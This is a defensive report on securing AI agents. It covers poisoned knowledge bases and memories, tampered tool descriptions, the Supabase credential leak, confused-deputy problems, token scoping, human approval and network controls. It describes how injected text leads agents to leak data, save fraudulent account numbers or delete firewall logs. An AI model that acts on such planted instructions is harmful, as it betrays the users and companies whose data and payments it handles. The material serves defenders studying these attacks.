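Poisoning training data differs from poisoning a knowledge base because the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns, which changes the model's weights. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard to do to a model from a company such as Google or Meta. It is also hard to undo, since it may require retraining the model. A poisoned knowledge base leaves the model unchanged, and deleting the poisoned passage ends the effect, provided that somebody finds it and the agent has not copied it elsewhere.

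### Results with realistic retrieval software

Company documents are longer than the texts in these experiments, so retrieval software has to split them. *Confundo* (2026) found that earlier attacks worked only on text that had not been split, such as short documents. Many systems also add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages.

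In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary chunking and reranking help against planted documents. With simple retrieval, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded on 84% to 93% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. With chunking and reranking, it succeeded on 12% to 17%. Chunking tends to separate the part of a planted document that resembles the question from the part that contains the false answer, and rerankers give higher scores to passages that make sense alone and answer the query directly.

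The team then wrote an attack for this kind of software. It makes each stretch of the planted document self-contained and tests drafts against several chunk sizes and a stand-in for the victim's reranker. The success rate went back up to between 89% and 96%, but fell to about 56% when the team left out the stand-in reranker.

These figures probably overstate the attacker's success somewhat. In the main tests, the attacker had open models of the same type as the victim's reranker. Even without an attack, the systems answered only 38% to 58% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct answer to displace. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which proposes a way to trace poisoned stretches of retrieved text, notes that success rates for one attacker acting alone can mislead when several attackers compete over the same subject. Still, chunking and reranking mainly stop text optimised for a simpler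 system. They are less likely to stop a paragraph in an onboarding pack that plainly explains how the company handles new bank accounts, because it is already self-contained and answers the query.

### SpAIware and other false memories

An employee has to upload the onboarding pack before it can do harm, but an attacker can poison the agent's memory without any employee uploading anything, because the agent decides what to save.

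In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app that he named SpAIware. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions in a document or website got into the app's memory feature. From then on, the app sent all of the user's conversations to the attacker's server, including new ones on unrelated subjects. It sent the text by requesting an invisible image from that server, with the text included in the image's web address. OpenAI has since stopped the app from sending data this way. The paper's main criticism is that a stranger's document could change the memory, which should have been a trusted record of the user's preferences.

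In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe an attack very similar to the accounts-payable fraud. An outsider emails the owner of an assistant and claims that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the owner later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The researchers tested a range of such attacks on five agent designs and four models, with an attacker who could only send email and had no access to the agent or its memory. The agents saved about 98% of the planted memories, and on average about 60% later influenced what the agent did.

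In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately. They planted text in 700 documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, and checked whether models saved a false memory about the user. In a new session without the document, they then checked whether the memory was retrieved and whether the model used it.

| Model | Saved, when the memory concerned preferences or beliefs | Saved, when it concerned the agent's actions | Acted on, once retrieved for a related task |
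|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom saved a false memory about actions, but it acted on most of those it found in its notes. Training a model to be careful about what it saves evidently doesn't make it equally careful about what it reads there. Measured from document to action, attacks succeeded in 3% to 66% of tasks related to the false memory, depending on the model. They succeeded in at most 5% of unrelated tasks, because the false memory rarely came up and was easy to ignore when it did.

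The team also tried 25 attacks on live products, of which 24 worked on ChatGPT and 24 on Claude. They chose attacks that had already worked in their tests, so the result confirms that the problem exists outside the laboratory but doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed. Milder versions are already in commercial use. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security team about planting recommendations in assistants' memories for profit.

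### Weaker results when the memory is full

Most of these experiments start with few or no genuine memories, while an agent that has worked for a year has plenty. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters, using a health-records agent whose users share one memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make the agent look up one patient's data under another patient's number. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. The rates fell to 7% and 0% when the memory held six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question. The test was small, with only one pair of patients, and neither model is recent.

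Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *MemoryDojo*. They ran agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna through long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each of five open-source memory systems. In each series, they added one hostile text to one tool result and did not intervene again. When the memory started empty, the text later changed the agent's behaviour at least once in 15% to 46% of the series, depending on the memory system. When a program tuned the text to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

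The team then filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations before a longer series of mixed tasks. The agents still saved the hostile text about as often as before, but genuine memories now competed with it for retrieval. The hostile text affected between 0% and 5% of later tasks. The rate for Letta, a memory system that had been among the most vulnerable, dropped to zero.

Even a low rate of affected tasks can matter, because someone who wants to divert a single large payment needs to affect only one task. With Memora, the worst system in this test, the text affected 5.3% of tasks but at least one task in 45% of the series.

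### What persistence adds

An ordinary injection ends with the session, when the context window is cleared, but a false memory carries over into later sessions without the attacker having to send anything again. In Yang and colleagues' longest series, the effect faded with four of the five memory systems. With Letta, which keeps a core set of notes permanently in the context, the agent was still following the hostile text in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

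Persistence also makes an attack harder to investigate. Suppose the accounts-payable agent saves a supplier's false account number in March and uses it in June. The June log contains a clerk's request, a memory lookup, a ledger query and an e-mail to treasury. The hostile message is in the March log, in a session where nothing went wrong. Someone who checks only how the agent behaved when it read the message will often find no misbehaviour. With the memory system Graphiti, the tuned texts triggered the harmful action in 4% of the sessions in which the agent first read them, but at some later point in 30% of the series.

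Deleting the original memory may not be enough either, because an agent that acts on a false memory saves a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the false instruction. With the tuned texts, such copies were present in 37% to 63% of the retrievals that brought up hostile text. Yang and colleagues suggest that an instruction looks like established practice when several memories agree on it. The agents still completed their ordinary tasks about as well as before, so their users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

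### Tool descriptions and add-on skills

An agent also reads the stored name, description and parameters of each of its tools, which the model uses to decide when and how to call the tool. Many tools now come from outside servers, which send the agent their lists of tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Skills for Anthropic's Claude and add-ons for the agent OpenClaw also bring in outside instructions for particular kinds of work.

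Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that tool documentation changes an agent's behaviour by definition, because the agent relies on it to learn how to use the tool. They compare this to a web page that loads scripts from elsewhere. A browser can limit what each script can access and refuse one that has changed since the page's developer approved it, but agents have no reliable equivalent.

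In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how a poisoned tool description could expose a user's WhatsApp messages. In its scenario, a user connects an agent to a genuine tool for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and also to an attacker's server that offers an unrelated, trivial tool. The attacker's server shows a harmless description when the user approves the tool, then later replaces it with one containing instructions to misuse the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sends the user's message history to the attacker's number, without needing to call the attacker's tool. The WhatsApp tool works as its developer intended, and encryption does not help because the message is sent from the user's own account.

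Malware scanners look for harmful code, but the harmful part here was a few sentences of English. Dependency scanners check an application's software packages against lists of versions with known flaws. Those lists don't cover descriptions sent by a remote server, which can change without a new version number. Both scanners are still worth running, because add-ons can contain scripts and tool servers depend on ordinary software libraries. A person who read the new description would probably have been suspicious, but the user had approved the old one.

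Google's Chrome team expects similar attacks through ordinary websites. WebMCP lets a web page offer its functions as tools to an agent in the visitor's browser, where the visitor may be logged in. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* summarises Chrome's 2026 guidance, which describes two threats, malicious manifests and contaminated outputs. In a malicious manifest, the website's operator hides instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. A contaminated output comes from a legitimate tool that returns hostile text written by someone else, for example in a product review.

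Chrome recommends safeguards that don't rely on the model noticing the poisoning: limiting the length of tool responses, restricting which sites an agent may deal with, asking the user before the agent acts, and assuming that a tool can change things unless its developer has marked it as read-only. Developers can also mark a tool's output as untrusted. Both marks depend on the developer's honesty, so they help with contaminated outputs but hardly at all with malicious manifests. Confirming actions takes the user's time, so an agent that asks about everything saves little work.

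### Permissions, checksums, backups and malware scans

Companies should protect knowledge bases, memories and tool descriptions with the well-tested controls that conventional security uses for stored data. These controls mostly prevent unauthorised changes, but a poisoned passage usually gets in through an authorised change.

Database write permissions stop outsiders and most employees from inserting passages directly, an ability that some early research on agent memory assumed attackers had. But the employee who uploaded the onboarding pack had editing rights, and the agent is authorized to write to its own memory. Read permissions limit who sees a passage but don't check whether it is true.

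A checksum is a short value computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. It can prove that a passage has not changed since it arrived, but not that the passage was true. Checksums are much more useful for tool descriptions. Software can record one when the user approves a tool and refuse to load any description that no longer matches, which would have stopped the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. However, the user must approve every legitimate update, and the check does not protect against a description that was already malicious when the user first approved it.

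Backups let a company return a store to an earlier state, but the company has to know how far back to go. If the agent saved the false account number in March and the fraud is discovered in June, every backup since March contains it. Restoring the February backup would remove the number, but also three months of genuine notes and documents. A malware scan of the onboarding pack would catch a malicious macro or file, but not the paragraph about bank accounts.

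### Controls on what enters the store

Several newer defences restrict what an agent may save. Torres and colleagues give the agent a written policy for saving memories, with three levels of strictness, and an optional screen that reviews each memory when the agent retrieves it. They report that this sharply reduces the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

Pulipaka and colleagues had mixed results with instructions of this kind. When they told GPT-5.5 not to form memories from outside content, it still saved 95% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs. Instructions that a program refined over many rounds cut this to 1%, or 15% when the attacker adapted to them. With the same refined instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved 6%, or 65% when the attacker adapted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none. The refined instructions did not stop any of the models from saving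 things when users directly asked them to.

All of these policies depend on a model to apply them. Saving only selected facts instead of whole conversations is not enough protection either, since *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive that selection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit.

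Ordinary code can enforce a stricter rule. The accounts-payable software could block the agent from saving anything to memory once a session has included an outside e-mail, or allow notes only in fixed fields such as a supplier's preferred language. No wording in an e-mail can override such a rule. But nearly every session in that office includes an outside e-mail, so the agent would remember almost nothing, and the company might do better to switch memory off.

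A less drastic option is to quarantine new text, keeping it out of retrieval until somebody has checked it or a set time has passed. This is practical for policy documents, which change slowly and usually have an owner who can say whether a passage is right. It is harder for memories, because an agent may save dozens a day. An injection detector can sort them first, but only a call to the supplier would show whether a note about a new bank account is true. Waiting can help, because the real supplier may complain in the meantime. But it also leaves the agent working from old information, including outdated account numbers for suppliers that really have changed theirs.

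### Provenance and expiry

Provenance is a record of where a piece of text came from and who could have changed it. If each memory is stored with the identifier of its source e-mail, the company can remove everything that came from one sender as soon as it learns of a fraud. Software can also exclude passages by outside authors when the agent searches for company rules, which would have prevented the agent from retrieving the onboarding pack in the earlier example.

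The record is hard to keep accurate. A model may condense a conversation into one note that draws on the clerk, the ledger and three suppliers. To be safe, the software has to give the note the label of its least trusted source, and over time most notes end up with that label. Even a correct label doesn't show that a note is true, because a supplier that the company has known for years can be mistaken or dishonest, or can lose control of its mailbox.

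Expiry dates limit how long a false memory can do harm, but they also delete some genuine knowledge. If the agent copies a false memory while acting on it, the copy gets a new date, so the software should count from the date of the original source, which again requires provenance. Short expiry dates also empty the store, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that planted text is most effective when the memory holds few entries. Expiring notes from outside sources sooner than the rest would avoid this.

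Sunil and colleagues combined ageing with a trust score for each memory and retrieved only memories that scored above a threshold. They found the threshold difficult to set because, depending on its value, the filter either rejected every entry or let subtle attacks through.

### Limiting the influence of any one passage

The defences described so far try to keep false text out or remove it. Another approach tries to stop any single passage from deciding the answer, so that false text does less harm if it gets in. In RobustRAG, one such design that Nie and colleagues describe, the model answers the question separately for each retrieved passage, and the software combines the answers. If one of five passages is false and the other four agree on the truth, the true answer wins by four to one. This takes five calls to the model instead of one, and it gives a poorer answer whenever the right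 one has to draw on several passages together.

Voting fails if the attacker has planted most of the retrieved passages, as in *PoisonedRAG*. Other defences group similar passages to find suspicious clusters, or compare the retrieved passages with what the model learned in training. Nie and colleagues tested four defences of these kinds against their adapted attack, which still succeeded on 65% to 86% of questions.

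The defences can also cause harm that the attack success rate does not show. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoned passages, and with and without a defence. Some defences prevented some of the attacks but also led to the attacker's answer on questions where it had not appeared without the defence. The choice of best defence depended partly on how the researchers judged answers. A company deciding whether a defence is worth using therefore needs to test it on clean questions as well as poisoned ones.

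Voting is hard to apply to company rules. A question about world history may have the right answer in dozens of passages, but a well-kept knowledge base states the rule about phoning suppliers only once, so ignoring lone passages would mean ignoring the real rule. It is simpler for the developer to put the few rules that protect money, such as this one, in the agent's fixed instructions than to rely on retrieval. No planted passage can outrank them there, although the model may still fail to follow them. The fixed instructions have room for only a few rules, and someone has to update them when the policy changes.

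## Authentication and authorisation when an agent acts on someone else's words

A false account number in a mailbox or in the agent's memory harms the company only when the agent acts on it, using its access to the ledger and the mail server. Both systems check who is connected and what that identity may do, and in the accounts-payable fraud the agent passed both checks.

Authentication and authorisation do not establish whose wishes an action serves. Ordinary business software rarely needs to establish this, because the person who logs in to the supplier portal also decides what to click. With an agent, the person who logs in and the person who decides what happens can be different. When the agent e-mails the new account number to treasury, the agent holds the connection, a clerk started the session, and an outsider chose the account. The mail server records the agent and perhaps the clerk,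 but not the outsider. The e-mail assistant that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested could likewise send replies that its user had not asked for.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In his short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells the "nearly true" story behind the term. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

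Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics for the programming language in a file in its own directory. To let it write that file, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to anything in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

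Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence. Making the compiler check file names would not have worked well, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the list of sensitive files kept changing. When Hardy last wrote down the operating system's rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

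He argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk point out in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that ordinary access control doesn't help. It checks only whether the program making the request has permission, and the compiler had it.

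### Tying authority to each request

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the user's authority, which would fail if the user had named the billing file. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to prefer a design based on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but can't give it one for the billing file because the user never had one. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file, but no general access to the directory.

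The security company Semgrep recommends the same remedy for agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). The remedy works well when the person misusing the agent is its own user. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to most of the file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. If the agent could act only with capabilities the insider had supplied, the deletion would fail.

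The outsider in the accounts-payable fraud is harder to stop because he only supplies text. The agent then acts on it with the clerk's authority, so software has no request it could tie to him. Each line of Hardy's compiler served either the user or Tymshare, and a programmer could have marked which. But the agent's request to e-mail treasury comes from a model that processed the developer's rules, the clerk's request and the outsider's message together, and nobody can reliably tell which of them produced it.

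David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike a classical confused deputy, which developers can fix. He advises developers to assume that a successful prompt injection does as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

Capabilities have limits in conventional programs too. Rajani and colleagues proved, for a small formal programming language, that capabilities stop confused-deputy attacks in which the attacker hands the deputy a reference to the target. They can miss attacks in which the attacker designates the target only implicitly, for example by supplying a value that affects which of the deputy's own references it uses. Restricting the language enough to stop these attacks as well made it useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where values came from stopped them with fewer restrictions, and some agent designs now track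 this too.

The company could still gain much from applying capabilities to the payee. The agent would pass treasury a reference to a verified supplier record instead of writing an account number in its e-mail, and ordinary software would fill in the number. The agent then could not name a new account, whatever it had read. It could still choose the wrong supplier or pass on a false invoice from a real one. Someone would also have to update the record when a supplier genuinely changed banks, and an attacker would target that procedure instead.

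### Three ways to give the agent access

At most companies, agents present a key or a token rather than a capability in Hardy's sense. The key or token is a string that the ledger or mail server accepts as proof of certain permissions. OAuth 2.0 is a common standard for issuing tokens. The accounts-payable agent could get its access in three ways, which differ in how much access an attacker can use through the agent.

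With a **shared service account**, the agent does all its work under one standing identity, which a few scripts may also use. The agent can read every supplier's ledger entries whichever clerk is logged in, so a junior clerk can learn things through it that the ledger would not show him directly. The account's key often lasts for months. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it.

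With a **full delegated token**, the agent gets all the permissions of the logged-in clerk. This fixes the classical confused deputy problem, because the junior clerk can no longer use the agent to exceed his own permissions. But the outsider can now use all of the clerk's permissions, including access to systems unrelated to invoices. NIST similarly criticises agents that run on a user's computer under the user's own account, because they can impersonate the user and act with far more access than the task needs.

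Ordinary code requests a new **narrow, short-lived token** for each invoice. A token might let the agent read one supplier's entries and send one message to treasury within the next five minutes. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets software specify permissions in this much detail. The code can also copy the payee's account number from the supplier record into the token, so that the mail tool rejects a payment instruction with any other number.

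| Access | Outsider asks for another supplier's balances | Outsider supplies a new account number | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Agent can send them | Instruction reaches treasury | The shared account |
| Clerk's full token | Agent can send any that the clerk can see | Instruction reaches treasury | The clerk |
| Narrow token for one invoice | No permission to read or send them | Instruction reaches treasury | Agent, clerk and invoice |
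| Narrow token that also fixes the account | No permission to read or send them | Mail tool rejects it | Agent, clerk and invoice |

The narrow token is clearly the best of these options, but restricting it by system, supplier and time does not stop the payment fraud. Stopping it requires a limit on what the message can contain, and the company can set that limit only because it already has a trustworthy account number on file.

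Ordinary code also has to set what each token allows, because if the model does this after reading the invoice, the outsider can influence the decision. This is feasible for invoices, which all go through much the same steps, but much harder for open-ended work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), asks the industry how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment, but does not offer an answer.

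Better protection against token theft would not have changed any of the results in the table, because the outsider stole nothing. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, for example, ties a token to a cryptographic key so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it. This is worth having, but the agent holds both the token and the key, so it would pass the check even while following the outsider's text.

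### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 researchers at General Analysis showed how much damage a credential with too much access can do. They targeted a database hosted by Supabase and connected to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Willison (2025) quotes their account of the set-up in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, an AI coding tool, to list the latest support tickets. The agent reads the customer-written tickets while connected to the database with a credential called service_role.

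The database had row-level security, which applies a rule to every row a query touches. A typical rule lets customers see only rows with their own customer number. The service_role credential bypasses all these rules, so the agent could carry out instructions in an attacker's support ticket with access to every table. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how the injected instructions directed private data back into a text field that the attacker could read.

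This was a demonstration, not a breach, and every component worked as designed. Row-level security would have stopped the attacker from reading the private tables directly. It had no effect on the agent because the agent's credential was exempt from those rules, and nothing in the query showed that a customer's text had prompted it. A credential subject to the rules would have limited the leak to the data they allowed the agent to read. A read-only credential would have stopped the agent from writing the data back into the ticket, but the agent could still have read the data and perhaps sent it out another way.

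### Permissions on retrieved passages

The same problem arises when an agent searches a knowledge base with its own broad permissions. A clerk who asks about pay might receive passages from a confidential salary review. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives a similar example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's.

Permission filtering at retrieval time prevents this. When software splits a document into passages, it stores with each one a list of the people or groups allowed to read the document. When the clerk's agent searches, the software looks up the clerk's groups and, before any text enters the context window, removes every passage the clerk is not allowed to read. Filtering works best before the software chooses the *k* most similar passages. If the software picks five passages first and then removes four that the clerk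 is not allowed to read, the agent has only one left, even if the sixth and seventh were useful and permitted.

The filter works regardless of what the model has read, because a passage that never reaches the context window cannot leak from it. But it depends on current permissions. If the company restricts a document after the software has copied its list of readers, the agent will keep retrieving the document until the software updates its copy. Notes that the agent saved from the document need the same restriction.

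Even a perfect filter checks only whether the clerk may read a passage, not where the agent sends it afterwards. The clerk is allowed to see suppliers' open balances, so the filter lets them through, and an agent following injected instructions can e-mail them to the outsider. Combining passages can also reveal more than any one of them does. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether the user may see the combined answer, but they put retrieval-augmented generation outside the scope of their project.

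### Accurate logs of a fraud

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies use the example of a procurement agent to show how over-broad access can make fraud hard to notice. In their scenario, an organisation lets the agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions through it. The resulting contract changes and payments set off no alert and are logged as the actions of a trusted agent.

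These logs correctly record which identity acted and that it had permission, but they contain nothing about the attacker. If the accounts-payable agent used the clerk's full token, its logs would be misleading, because they would identify the clerk as the sender of the fraudulent instruction. Companies that handle payments often need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that people cannot credibly deny what they authorised. These logs would not provide it, because the clerk could truthfully deny authorising the instruction.

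A more useful log entry would name the agent, the clerk, the task, and every source whose text was in the context window when the model requested the action. After discovering the fraud, the company could use such entries to find every payment instruction the agent sent with the outsider's e-mail in its context. The entries would not prove which text caused an instruction, and asking the model to record its reasons would not prove it either, since the outsider's text could have shaped those too.

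Booth and colleagues also ask how to make logs of agents' actions and intent tamper-proof. An agent that can write to logs can delete them, as the patching agent did with the firewall logs, so the agencies advise preventing agents from writing to logs at all. Tamper-proofing preserves only what the software recorded, though, and recording more makes logs harder to search. According to the agencies, agents' long reasoning chains and large amounts of context already make it hard to find anything meaningful in their logs.

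### Dropping the agent's privileges when it reads

If nobody can tell whose words an agent is acting on, the software can assume they came from the least trusted source. David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A company would not give a stranger access to its privileged tools, so it should not give that access to a model reading a stranger's e-mail.

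The rule would have stopped the Supabase attack. Once the agent read a customer's ticket, it would have had only that customer's access to the database, and row-level security would have applied as usual. The rule would also stop the invoice fraud. The outsider is not writing from the supplier's domain, so he counts as a stranger, and strangers cannot query the ledger or send instructions to treasury.

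Unfortunately, the rule would stop most of the agent's legitimate work as well. The agent's job is to read invoices from outside the company and then use the ledger and e-mail treasury, which no supplier may do. The rule becomes stricter still when the agent reads several messages in one session. If *C*, *A* and *B* are the sets of actions open to the clerk, supplier A and supplier B, then after reading an e-mail from each supplier the agent may do only what all three may do:

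*C* ∩ *A* ∩ *B*

Suppliers A and B may each see only their own invoices, so an agent limited to what both may see can't see either supplier's invoices. The restriction lasts for the rest of the session because the suppliers' e-mails stay in the context window. If the agent saves a note about what it read, the restriction should apply again whenever it retrieves that note.

The company can keep some of the agent's usefulness by starting a separate session for each message. An agent that reads an e-mail from a supplier with a verified identity could then tell that supplier when to expect payment, as the web portal would. For invoices, the company could have a model with no tools read the e-mail and fill in a form with the order number and the amount. Ordinary code would check the form before a privileged program used it. The privileged program would never read the outsider's prose, but it would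 still receive values that the outsider chose, so the form should have no field for a bank account.

Under this rule, an agent is about as safe as a conventional application that serves the same people. If the portal lets suppliers change their bank details online, an attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox may be able to change them through the agent as well. The rule most restricts agents that read the open web, since anyone can write a web page. A coding agent that has read a stranger's documentation would no longer be allowed to change its user's files. Developers who find this too restrictive can check each requested action against a policy instead, which permits more but requires someone to write the policy.

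### Human approval

Asking a person is the most direct way to find out whose wishes an action serves. Before the agent e-mails treasury, the software can show the clerk the message and send it only if the clerk agrees. The agencies' guidance recommends requiring human approval at decision points and providing ways to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions.

Human approval works as an authorisation control only if the approver has information that the attacker did not supply. In the accounts-payable process, an employee at the treasury desk already releases each transfer, but the instruction doesn't show that the account number came from a stranger. A better approval screen would show the account number from the supplier record next to the new one and require a call to a phone number the company already had. The software must also send exactly the message that the employee approved, or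 the agent could change it afterwards.

People may also stop reading the requests. NIST compares this with attacks on logins that require confirmation on a phone, in which the attacker triggers one request after another until the victim approves one. It argues that agents that ask too often train their users to click "allow" without thinking. This is plausible, but the post relies on the analogy and gives no approval rates for agents.

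A high approval rate would not prove much by itself, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose the agent handles 60 invoices a day and asks the clerk for approval three times per invoice. The clerk then gets 180 requests a day, which take half an hour at ten seconds each. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, the clerk sees a fraudulent one about every eleven working weeks, and approving everything unread is the right decision 99.99% of the time. To measure habituation, the company would have to insert test requests that should be refused and count how many the clerk catches.

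One response is to ask for approval less often, and only for actions that matter. In this office, that might mean asking only when an account number differs from the one on file. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a series of steps in advance. This limits which tools the agent may use, but an honest payment and the fraud would both fit the plan "read the invoice, check the ledger, e-mail treasury". The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a human when the stakes are high. Agents that use the same model and read the same e-mail are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several people.

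Attackers can also exploit an agent's ability to ask the user for information. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets the user be asked for further information during a task. NIST warns that it could also be used to request passwords, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

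### Identity standards for agents

Companies can start from existing standards when they design agent identity. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists some that could apply, and NIST's August post adds newer ones.

| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives running software a cryptographic identity |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and revokes identities across several systems |
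| OpenID Connect | Carries information about who logged in and what they consented to |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue tokens that grant access |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from the attributes of users and resources, and supports delegation |
| Transaction Tokens (in development) | Pass details of the authorisation along a chain of calls, to help narrow it at each step |

These standards establish who is connected and what that identity may do. They can also record that an agent acts for a particular clerk, though many companies' agents cannot yet show this. None of the standards listed in the concept paper was designed to establish whose wishes an action serves. The paper does address this problem. It raises the question of how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and it proposes tracking the sources of prompts and data so that access decisions can take them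 into account.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) was one submission to a separate NIST consultation on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus in those submissions that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several companies called for each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, limited permissions, and a way to revoke them at machine speed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who want agents handled within existing security frameworks, likewise recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of agents, and blocking any agent not listed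 in it.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in which Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. Humans should step in when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, so that injected text cannot expand those permissions.

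According to the principles, no single control solves the confused deputy problem. Stopping it takes delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. Together, these would limit which of the accounts-payable agent's permissions the outsider could use, but they would stop the false payment only if the fixed rules covered the account number.

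NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans to build demonstrations and publish a practice guide with working examples. In November 2026, Galluzzo's conference session still described the project as planned, and the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. (Federal agencies now write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) The concept paper also defers the question of agents from untrusted outside sources. If a supplier starts using its own agent to send invoices, the company will have to decide how far to trust that agent.

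## Network security when an attack uses permitted connections

An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can leak data only if the data has a route out of the company. Network controls restrict these routes, and they run on separate equipment or in the operating system, where nothing in the agent's context window can change their rules. But most of them allow or block a connection based on which machines it links, and attacks on agents tend to use connections the company has already approved.

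### What each control inspects

Suppose the company lets the accounts-payable agent open the tracking pages of a few freight carriers so it can confirm a delivery before requesting payment. One carrier's site displays customers' notes about their shipments. An outsider leaves a note there, in polite business English, asking whoever handles the invoice to e-mail a statement of open balances to a certain address. The agent reads the page, treats the request as part of its job and sends the statement.

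| Control | What it inspects | What it finds here |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Addresses, ports and protocols | Permitted connections to the carrier and the mail server |
| Web application firewall | Requests to the company's own web applications, which it compares with patterns of known attacks | Nothing, because the agent fetched the note from someone else's site |
| Segmentation | Connections between parts of the internal network | The agent's usual connection to the ledger |
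| Outbound allow-list | The destination of each outgoing connection | A carrier on the list |
| Data-loss filter | The content of outgoing messages and files | A statement of balances like those the company sends every day |

A web application firewall would have done little better if the outsider had typed the note into the company's own portal, because it mainly scans for fragments of code and the note is plain English.

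Encryption also hides much of this traffic. On an ordinary HTTPS connection, a firewall can see the server's address, how much data passes and usually the site's name, but not which page the agent opened or what was on it. A company can use an inspection proxy to decrypt the traffic, scan it and encrypt it again. The proxy can find malware and known attack code, but the outsider's note contains neither and, like the fraudulent invoice, reads as ordinary business prose.

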